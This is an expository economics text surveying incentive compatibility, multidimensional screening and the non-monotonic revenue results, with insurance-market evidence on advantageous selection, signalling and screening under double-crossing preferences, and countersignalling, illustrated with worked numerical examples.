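Several agents may report to one mechanism, as bidders do in an auction. The mechanism is *Bayesian* incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is best on average, given what an agent believes about the others' types. It is *dominant-strategy* incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is best whatever the others report, so an agent needs no beliefs about them. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is the stricter requirement, but in some models the designer loses nothing by imposing it.

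Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found exactly when this is always so. Fix a finite set of types and prizes, and let the number of agents, the available alternatives and the probabilities of types vary, with types independent across agents. Every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart, with the same expected payoff for every type and the same expected total surplus, if and only if one can write the value of prize x to type θ as

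M(θ)f(x) + m(θ) + g(x).

Types can therefore differ in how they compare prizes only through a single number, M(θ). When utility is linear in money, this is the earlier two-function form for lotteries with one of the two functions of type constant.

One can test the condition on three types and three prizes at a time. With one type and one prize as the baseline, a two-by-two table lists how much more each of the other types gains than the baseline type from switching from the baseline prize to each of the other prizes. The condition requires the determinant of this table to be zero. Suppose the prizes are "nothing", "good 1" and "good 2", and the types are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). With type (2, 2) and "nothing" as the baseline, the extra gains are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the determinant is (−1)(−1) − (1)(1) = 0. These types have two components, but they lie on a line, so one number describes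 them. If type (3, 3) replaces type (1, 3), the extra gains are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the determinant is −2 and the condition fails.

The condition always holds when there are only two types or two prizes, but it fails for almost every assignment of values when there are at least three of each. When it fails, some environment has a Bayesian mechanism with no dominant-strategy counterpart, though a counterpart may still exist in the particular environment a designer faces.

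### What the best menu looks like

In the affine case, a seller can describe every incentive-compatible menu, but finding the best one is still hard. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, traces the difficulty to the order of types. With one dimension and single crossing, the seller knows in advance that each type is most tempted to imitate the one just below it, and the virtual surplus formula relies on this. With several dimensions, who is tempted to imitate whom depends on the menu the seller is trying to find.

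The best menu also differs from what the one-dimensional theory would suggest. In the earlier example, buyers' types are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the seller's best menu leaves type θ a rent of (θ − 1)². If the seller adds a fixed fee of 0.01, the tenth of buyers with types below 1.1 leave. The fee brings in 0.009 per original buyer, but the lost sales cost about 0.0097, so the fee lowers profit.

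Now suppose the good has two attributes and the seller prices each with the old tariff. Buyers' values for the two attributes are independent, and each is spread evenly between 1 and 2. A fee of 0.01 drives away only buyers whose two rents add up to less than 0.01. These are about 0.8% of buyers, because a buyer's rents are that small only if the buyer has a low value for both attributes. The fee brings in about 0.0099, and the lost sales cost about 0.0013. Mark Armstrong proved in 1996 that, with several dimensions, the best menu typically excludes some buyers for this reason.

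Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, found that the best menu usually also pools buyers who do buy. If the seller could ignore all but the first-order conditions for buyers' choices, it would leave zero surplus to types along the two lower edges of the square. But if types (1, 1.3) and (1.3, 1) get no positive payoff from any option, neither does the type halfway between them, because its payoff from each option is the average of theirs. The set of buyers with zero surplus must therefore be convex, and its boundary becomes a straight line. In the example with values between 1 and 2, buyers whose values add up to less than about 2.39, about 7.5% of the total, buy nothing.

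Just above this line, Rochet and Choné's solution gives all buyers with the same sum of values the same product, which has equal amounts of both attributes. These buyers therefore choose from a single line of basic models, and only buyers with higher values get products tailored to their tastes. This pooling occurs even with evenly spread types and simple costs, whereas in the one-dimensional theory it came from an awkward distribution of types or from costs.

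Part of this solution was wrong. Rochet credits Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg with pointing out the mistake in 2010, and *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023) describes an overlooked form of pooling that affects a significant share of buyers. The range of products is a line that widens smoothly into the full range, a shape Rochet compares to a stingray. *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane* (2024) shows how the pattern of pooling changes as all buyers' values rise by the same amount. It left open whether the boundary between pooled and separated buyers could have cusps or rapid oscillations. *Global regularity and free boundary geometry in the planar Choné-Rochet model* (2026) proves that the well-behaved ("tamed") part of this boundary is locally a smooth curve.

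No simple form of menu is best for all distributions of types. Lahr and Niemeyer's *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2024) characterises the incentive-compatible mechanisms among which optimal ones are found. When a seller has several goods, every mechanism that satisfies the incentive and participation constraints is arbitrarily close to one that is uniquely optimal for some distribution of types.

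### Higher values, lower revenue

Hart and Reny (2015), in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*, showed that a seller of several goods can earn less when buyers' values rise. This never happens when the seller has only one good.

For example, a seller with two goods and no costs faces ten buyers. It offers the first good for 1, the second for 2 and both for 4, and each buyer may choose only one option. Indifferent buyers take the more expensive option, which the seller can ensure by discounting it slightly.

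| Buyer's values | Number of buyers | Choice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | first good | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | second good | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 4 | both | 4 |

Revenue is 3 + 6 + 16 = 25. Suppose one of the buyers with values (1, 2) comes to value the first good at 2. This buyer switches to the first good, because it now gives a payoff of 1 while the second good gives 0. The buyer's payment falls from 2 to 1, so revenue falls to 24.

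The seller can't avoid the loss by changing the menu. To prove this, add up the following constraints for the new population:

- twice the constraint that type (2, 3) doesn't gain by imitating type (1, 2),
- twice the constraint that type (2, 3) doesn't gain by imitating type (2, 2),
- three times the constraint that type (2, 2) doesn't gain by imitating type (1, 1), and
- the participation constraints of types (1, 1) and (1, 2), taken six and four times.

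The payments add up to the seller's revenue. The remaining terms on the other side add up to at most 24, with 20 from giving both goods to type (2, 3), 2 from giving the first good to type (2, 2) and 2 from giving the second good to type (1, 2). So no menu earns more than 24, even with lotteries.

Hart and Reny identified two cases in which revenue can't fall as values rise. In one, the optimal mechanism is deterministic and treats the goods symmetrically. In the other, its prices are submodular, which for two goods means that buying both together never costs more than buying them separately. The prices in the example aren't submodular, because the two goods cost 4 together and only 3 separately.

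A seller could avoid the problem by using only menus on which buyers with higher values never pay less, but this can greatly reduce revenue. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan's *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* proves that with k goods, the seller can earn at most k times as much from such a menu as from selling the goods separately or as one bundle. With the best unrestricted menu, the seller can earn arbitrarily more than that.

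### Searchable menus

Yang and Dworczak (2026), in *Searchable Menus*, look for a substitute for single crossing by restricting the menu instead of buyers' preferences. A menu is *searchable* if the seller can arrange its options in a line so that, for every buyer, any option at least as good as its neighbours is at least as good as everything on the menu. They also require that a buyer's best options lie next to one another. A buyer can then find a best option by starting anywhere and moving to a better neighbour until there is none.

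A finite menu is searchable exactly when the groups of buyers who want each successive upgrade are nested, meaning that everyone who would take an upgrade would also take the one before it, and everyone who strictly prefers an upgrade also strictly prefers the one before it. Suppose the options are nothing, the first good for 1, and both goods for 4. A buyer who values the first good at 0 and the second at 5 gets payoffs of 0, −1 and 1. Starting from nothing, this buyer would stop because the next option is worse, although buying both goods is better. Suppose instead that the middle option is a one-half chance of each good for 1, and both goods cost 3. A buyer then wants the first upgrade if their average value for the two goods is at least 1 and the second if it is at least 2, so the groups are nested.

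When types are one-dimensional and strict single crossing holds, every menu without useless options is searchable if the seller arranges it by quality. With several dimensions, requiring searchability rules out some of these menus. Yang and Dworczak proved that a seller with n goods, facing buyers who may have any non-negative values, always has a best searchable menu with at most n paid options. In this menu, each option gives at least as high a chance of every good as the one before, and the last gives all the goods for sure. Revenue from the best searchable menu never falls when buyers' values rise.

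Searchability keeps the nesting that single crossing provides without requiring a ranking of types, and the seller chooses how to rank the options. But the best searchable menu may earn only a tiny fraction of what an unrestricted menu would. In a menu of upgrades, a buyer with higher values gains at least as much from each upgrade and so never pays less, which means the bound of Ben Moshe and colleagues applies. Yang and Dworczak argue that a seller may still prefer a searchable menu if buyers who find a menu confusing make mistakes or leave, and they suggest experiments to test whether searchable menus reduce errors.

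### Evidence from insurance

If insurance customers' only private information is their risk, riskier people gain more from extra coverage. Among customers whom the insurer treats alike, those with more coverage should therefore make more claims. This prediction can fail if customers also differ privately in how much they dislike uncertainty. Suppose full coverage costs 650. One person expects losses of 500 and would pay an extra 100 to avoid the uncertainty, while another expects losses of 300 and would pay an extra 400. Only the second person buys coverage, although the first has higher expected losses.

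Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié tested the prediction in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), using about 20,000 contracts of young French drivers. After controlling for what the insurer knew, they found no significant correlation between comprehensive coverage and accidents. This could mean that new drivers know little more about their own risk than insurers do, or that risk and caution offset each other.

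Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry separated these explanations in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006). They followed about 5,000 older Americans from 1995 to 2000, of whom about 16% entered a nursing home. People's own estimates of their chance of entering one predicted whether they did, even after controlling for how insurers would have classified them. Those with higher estimates were also more likely to hold long-term care insurance, so customers had private information about their risk and acted on it. Yet the insured were no more likely than the uninsured to enter a nursing home. People who took more preventive health measures, or who always wore seat belts, were more likely to buy insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home.

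In *Sources of Advantageous Selection* (2008), Hanming Fang, Michael Keane and Dan Silverman found a stronger reversal in Medigap, private insurance for costs that American Medicare leaves uncovered. People with Medigap spent about $4,000 less on medical care than people without it. Among people in similar health, those with Medigap spent about $2,000 more, so the lower total came from healthier people buying more insurance. Cognitive ability was an important reason for this, along with income, education and how far ahead people planned. After accounting for these factors, the researchers found that people with higher expected medical costs were more likely to buy, as the one-dimensional theory predicts.

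In *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice* (2007), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied more than 100,000 customers of an Israeli car insurer and estimated that those who were more averse to risk also tended to have more accidents. In that market, higher risk and greater risk aversion both led riskier drivers to buy more coverage, instead of offsetting each other.

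## What happens when indifference curves cross twice?

A higher type may need a smaller reward than a lower type to increase its signal when the signal is low, but a larger reward when the signal is high. The two types' indifference curves can then cross twice, even though the signal and the type each have only one dimension. *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) analyses this case.

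### A worker who faces a test

In one of their examples, a worker sends a signal s and then takes a test. A worker of type θ passes with probability θ and earns λ. A worker who fails earns λt, where t is the worker's *reputation*, meaning the type that employers expect after seeing the signal. In a numerical version, the payoff is

λ[θ + (1 − θ)t] − s/θ − s²/2.

Higher types have lower signalling costs, as in Spence's model, but they benefit less from a reputation because it affects their pay only if they fail. To compensate type θ for a slightly higher signal s, pay after failure must rise at the rate (1/θ + s)/(1 − θ). When s is small, higher types need a smaller increase because their 1/θ term is lower. When s is large, they need a larger increase because the s term, which is the same for all types, is divided by their lower chance of failure, 1 − θ.

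The table gives the extra pay after failure that two types need in return for sending a signal instead of none.

| Signal | Type 0.2 | Type 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| 8 | 90 | 86.7 |
| 10 | 125 | 125 |
| 12 | 165 | 170 |

Each column gives an indifference curve, and the curves cross at signals of 0 and 10. An extra 44 for a signal of 5 attracts only type 0.4, while an extra 167 for a signal of 12 attracts only type 0.2.

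For each further unit of the signal, type 0.4 needs less than type 0.2 up to a signal of 5, and more after that. Chen and colleagues call this boundary the *dividing line*. In the example, the line for types θ and θ′ is at s = (1 − θ − θ′)/(θθ′). Single crossing holds below the line and reverses above it. If two types' indifference curves touch at the dividing line, the higher type's curve bends upward more sharply and lies above the other curve everywhere else. So if the lower type prefers the point where the curves touch to some alternative, the higher type does too.

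Chen and colleagues also assume that the dividing line falls as either type rises. At any given signal, the rate of compensation is therefore lowest for one type and rises as types get further from it in either direction. In the example, that type is 0.4 at a signal of 1.25 and 0.25 at a signal of 8.

The same pattern can arise without a test. For example, someone with a risky project can signal ability by persisting with it. Able people are more willing to persist at first because they are more likely to succeed if the project is sound. But they also lose hope faster if success doesn't come, and eventually they become less willing to persist than less able people.

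### Low types separate and high types pool

Suppose types are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 and λ = 100. If each type signalled just enough to deter lower types from imitating it, as under single crossing, signals would reach the dividing line at a type of about 0.34. Beyond that point, a slightly higher type needs more compensation than the type below it to signal further. Any increase in signal and reputation that left the lower type indifferent would make the higher type worse off, so the types can't all separate.

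The following is an equilibrium that satisfies criterion D1.

| Type | Signal | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Just below 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 2.87 | 0.35 |

Under single crossing, D1 would break up the pool at 2.87. Here it doesn't, because employers attribute a slightly higher signal to type 0.34 (approximately), which has the lowest rate of compensation, rather than to the highest type. A worker who signalled slightly more would therefore incur a higher signalling cost and get a slightly worse reputation. Employers attribute a slightly lower signal to type 0.20, which has the highest rate, so workers don't gain by signalling less either.

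Chen and colleagues proved that every equilibrium satisfying D1 has the same general form, with full separation and full pooling as special cases.

1. Types below a threshold θ₀ reveal themselves, with signals that rise with type.
2. At the threshold, reputation jumps from θ₀ to the average of a pool that includes the highest type. The signal must jump as well to keep type θ₀ indifferent, which leaves a gap that nobody uses.
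3. Above the threshold, types share signals. The signal rises with type up to a peak and then falls, unless it is flat throughout. Type θ₀ sends the same signal as the highest type, and partners get closer together towards the peak.

The signal can't fall and then rise as type increases. Suppose it did for three types θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃, with θ₂ sending the lowest signal and θ₃ the highest. Since θ₁ signals more than θ₂, its signal is above the dividing line for θ₁ and θ₂. Since θ₁ signals less than θ₃, its signal is below the dividing line for θ₁ and θ₃. The line would then be higher for θ₁ and θ₃ than for θ₁ and θ₂, but by assumption it is lower for the pair with the higher type. When signals vary continuously with type, the other cases reduce to this one.

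Whole intervals of types may send the same signal, as in the table, or exactly two types may share one. When only two types share a signal, each could imitate the other's neighbours, who send slightly different signals. Neither type gains from this only if both have the same rate of compensation at the shared signal. In the example, types 0.25 and 0.5 can form such a pair only at a signal of 2, and types 0.3 and 0.4 only at 2.5.

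Whether pairs can form depends on how common each type is. As the shared signal rises, the higher partner's rate of compensation rises faster than the lower partner's, so the partners in successive pairs must get closer together quickly enough to keep the rates equal. This is easier if high types are scarce, since each step up among the low partners then uses up a wider range of high partners. With λ = 100, Chen and colleagues found pairs when the density of types falls linearly to zero at 0.5. When pairs are impossible over some range, their construction switches to a flat pool, then back to pairs if possible. They proved that this always produces an equilibrium if the density of types is continuous and positive.

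A larger λ increases the reward for a good reputation and leads to more pooling. If λ is at least about 622 and types are evenly spread, all types can send the same signal, at any level from about 4.4 to 8. Under single crossing, a larger reward would only spread the signals further apart.

### Why checking neighbours is not enough

Suppose an employer could set pay after failure directly and offered three options, each meant for one type. The table shows by how much the extra pay in each option exceeds what each type needs.

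| Option | Type 0.2 | Type 0.3 | Type 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, no extra pay (for type 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal 10, extra pay 120 (for type 0.3) | −5 | 0.95 | −5 |
| Signal 5, extra pay 40 (for type 0.4) | −6.9 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

No type gains by imitating a neighbour, but type 0.4 gains by imitating type 0.2. Single crossing would rule this out, because type 0.4, like type 0.3, would prefer a signal of 10 for 120 to no signal.

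Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the local constraints with the pairing of types.

1. Up to the peak, signals rise with type and stay below the dividing line. For any two of these types, single crossing holds along the part of the higher type's indifference curve that matters. The usual argument then shows that none of them gains by imitating another, however distant.
2. Each type above the peak has the same option as some type below it, and the same rate of compensation there. Its indifference curve touches its partner's and lies above it everywhere else. Since the partner prefers this option to every other, the higher type does too.

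The employer's menu fails the second step because type 0.4 has an option that no lower type shares.

### Finitely many types

*Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences: The Case of Discrete Types* (Chen, Ishida and Suen 2022, a working paper published in 2024) adapts the analysis to any finite number of types. A type may now randomise, as type 0.2 does in the middle row below. The table assumes equal numbers of types 0.2 and 0.4.

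| λ | Signal of type 0.2 | Signal of type 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 375 | 0 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.6 | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 |

Type 0.4 can separate without crossing the dividing line at 5 when λ is 200, but not when λ is larger. In that case, the two types can pool only at a signal of exactly 5. At a lower shared signal, type 0.4 would gain by signalling slightly more, and at a higher one, by signalling slightly less.

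With more types, the signal still never falls and then rises as type increases. Every type above the peak must still share its signal with a lower type, but some types between the threshold and the peak may now have a signal to themselves. Only types below the peak can randomise.

An equilibrium that satisfies D1 always exists. With two types it is unique, but with three or more there are usually many. For example, if types 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are equally common and λ is 500, all three types can send the same signal at any level between 2.5 and 5.

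### Countersignalling

*Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) attributes countersignalling, in which the highest types signal less than those in the middle, to extra information that the receiver has. In the paper's example, job applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer, and the lowest and highest types are equally common. The two higher types had good grades and can mention them at no cost. An applicant of the lowest type would have to lie, at a cost of at least 300. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends the highest type, never the lowest, and the middle type half the time.

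In one equilibrium, only the middle type mentions grades, so the employer pays 700 to any applicant who does. If a middle type kept quiet about grades, the employer would take it for the highest type half the time and for the lowest type otherwise, so its pay would average 650. The highest type earns 900 by keeping quiet, because the boss's recommendation shows it isn't the lowest type.

The cost of signalling still satisfies the usual assumption here, but the benefit now differs across types. Mentioning grades raises expected pay by 300 for the lowest type and 50 for the middle type, and lowers it by 200 for the highest type. As in the example with the test, higher types gain less from the signal because other evidence will count in their favour. The boss doesn't need to be fully reliable. If the boss wrongly recommends the lowest type a quarter of the time and fails to recommend the highest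 type equally often, the changes in expected pay are 112.5, 50 and −12.5, and the equilibrium still holds.

The highest type would keep quiet even if mentioning its grades gave it a direct benefit of up to 200, so it is not merely saving effort. Raising the cost of the signal can also lead the highest type to start using it. If mentioning grades cost the middle type more than 50, that type would stop, and silence would no longer distinguish the highest type from the middle type.

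Feltovich and colleagues also proved that with an unlimited range of signals, whenever a countersignalling equilibrium exists, so does one in which all types separate. But if the best countersignalling equilibrium survives the intuitive criterion, every type prefers it to every separating equilibrium. In an experiment, they had subjects play two games that differed only in whether the receiver had extra information. Subjects behaved almost identically in both games at first, but high types came to countersignal often in the game with extra information and almost never in the other.

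According to Chen and colleagues, a model with three types gives only a partial picture. With many types, the highest type usually sends the same signal as an intermediate type rather than the lowest type, and the types between those two send many slightly different signals.

Countersignalling can occur even when indifference curves don't cross twice. Chen and colleagues contrast their model with one by Araujo, Gottlieb and Moreira (2007), in which workers differ in intelligence and perseverance. The marginal cost of schooling falls with the product of the two, and an interview reveals a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are equal and two workers both score 1, one with intelligence 0.3 and perseverance 0.7, the other with the reverse. Their schooling costs are the same, so their indifference curves coincide and they choose the same amount of schooling. In this model, preferences alone determine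 which workers make the same choice, whereas in Chen and colleagues' double-crossing model it also depends on how common each type is.

### Double crossing in screening

Matthews and Moore (1987) studied a monopolist that chooses both the quality of its product and the length of the warranty. Buyers' types have one dimension, but each contract has two attributes and a price. Brett and Weymark (2017), in *Matthews–Moore Single- and Double-Crossing*, explain that each curve in this model shows the payoff from one contract as the buyer's type varies, so it is not an indifference curve. If no two curves cross more than once or touch, the seller needs to check only neighbouring types, however many attributes the contracts have. The curves meet this condition if higher types will pay more for extra units of every attribute and, of any two contracts, one has at least as much of every attribute.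 If one contract has higher quality and the other a longer warranty, their curves may cross more than once.

Matthews and Moore's double-crossing property allows two crossings. In the employer's menu above, the payoffs from the first two options cross in this way, since only type 0.3 prefers the second. Matthews and Moore solved the monopolist's problem without the constraints that stop a buyer from imitating higher types. They showed that each type is then indifferent between its own contract and the next lower type's. They then used double crossing to show that the solution also satisfies the omitted constraints, so the binding constraints are the same as in the standard screening problem.

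With a single attribute, incentive constraints between distant types may bind in addition to the local ones. Araujo and Moreira (2010), in *Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition*, studied optimal contracts in which the chosen action may fall over one range of types and rise over another. Two distant types may then choose the same action while the types between them choose a different one. Suppose types θ₁ and θ₂ buy the same quality q under a smooth tariff. Each type's marginal value of quality must equal the marginal price, so v_q(q, θ₁) = v_q(q, θ₂). Otherwise, one of them would gain by taking an option meant for the other's neighbours.

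The seller therefore can't adjust the two types' qualities separately. If it raises the marginal price at q slightly, the two types that buy q change at rates proportional to 1/v_qθ(q, θ₁) and 1/v_qθ(q, θ₂). Let g(q, θ) be the marginal virtual surplus from quality, multiplied by the density of types. If the lowest type still has the lowest rent, the best menu satisfies

g(q, θ₁)/v_qθ(q, θ₁) = g(q, θ₂)/v_qθ(q, θ₂).

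Araujo and Moreira describe this as keeping the same trade-off between rent and distortion, measured in units of the agent's marginal rent. The two denominators have opposite signs because quality falls with type at θ₁ and rises at θ₂. So unless both numerators are zero, one type gets more quality than the seller would choose for it alone, and the other gets less.

Even if quality rises with type throughout, a distant constraint may fail. Schottmüller (2015), in *Adverse selection without single crossing*, studied monotone solutions in a setting where the dividing line rises with type and single crossing holds above it. For example, let types run from 0 to 1 and let

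v(q, θ) = θq²/2 − θ²q/2.

Then v_qθ = q − θ, so the dividing line is at q = θ. Suppose the seller wants to give type θ the quality θ + k, with k positive, and sets prices by the envelope formula. Quality rises with type and is always above the dividing line, so every local constraint holds. If a type imitates another that is lower by L, its loss is

L²(3k − L)/6.

This is negative when L is greater than 3k. With k = 0.2, type 1 gains about 0.067 by imitating type 0, even though it wouldn't gain by imitating any type above 0.4. The schedule is incentive compatible only if k is at least 1/3. At k = 1/3, type 1 is indifferent between its own option and type 0's, and strictly prefers both to any other.

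The loss from imitating a lower type r is the integral of v_qθ over all types s between r and the true type and, for each s, all qualities between q(r) and q(s). In the example, v_qθ is negative wherever the quality q is below the type s, and the range of integration includes such points only when r and the true type are far enough apart.

In the *Supplement to "Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences"* (2022), Chen and colleagues show that whether local constraints are enough depends on which way the dividing line moves as type rises. If the line falls, as in their signalling model and in Araujo and Moreira's screening model, local constraints are enough as long as every type's option lies in the region where single crossing holds. If it rises, as in Schottmüller's model, they are enough in the region where single crossing is reversed.

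A seller who wants k = 0.2 therefore has to change the schedule, for example by raising the quality sold to the lowest types. At a quality of 0.2, type 1 values a small increase less than type 0 does. If the seller raises type 0's quality, and raises the price by the most type 0 would pay for the increase, type 0's option becomes less attractive to type 1.
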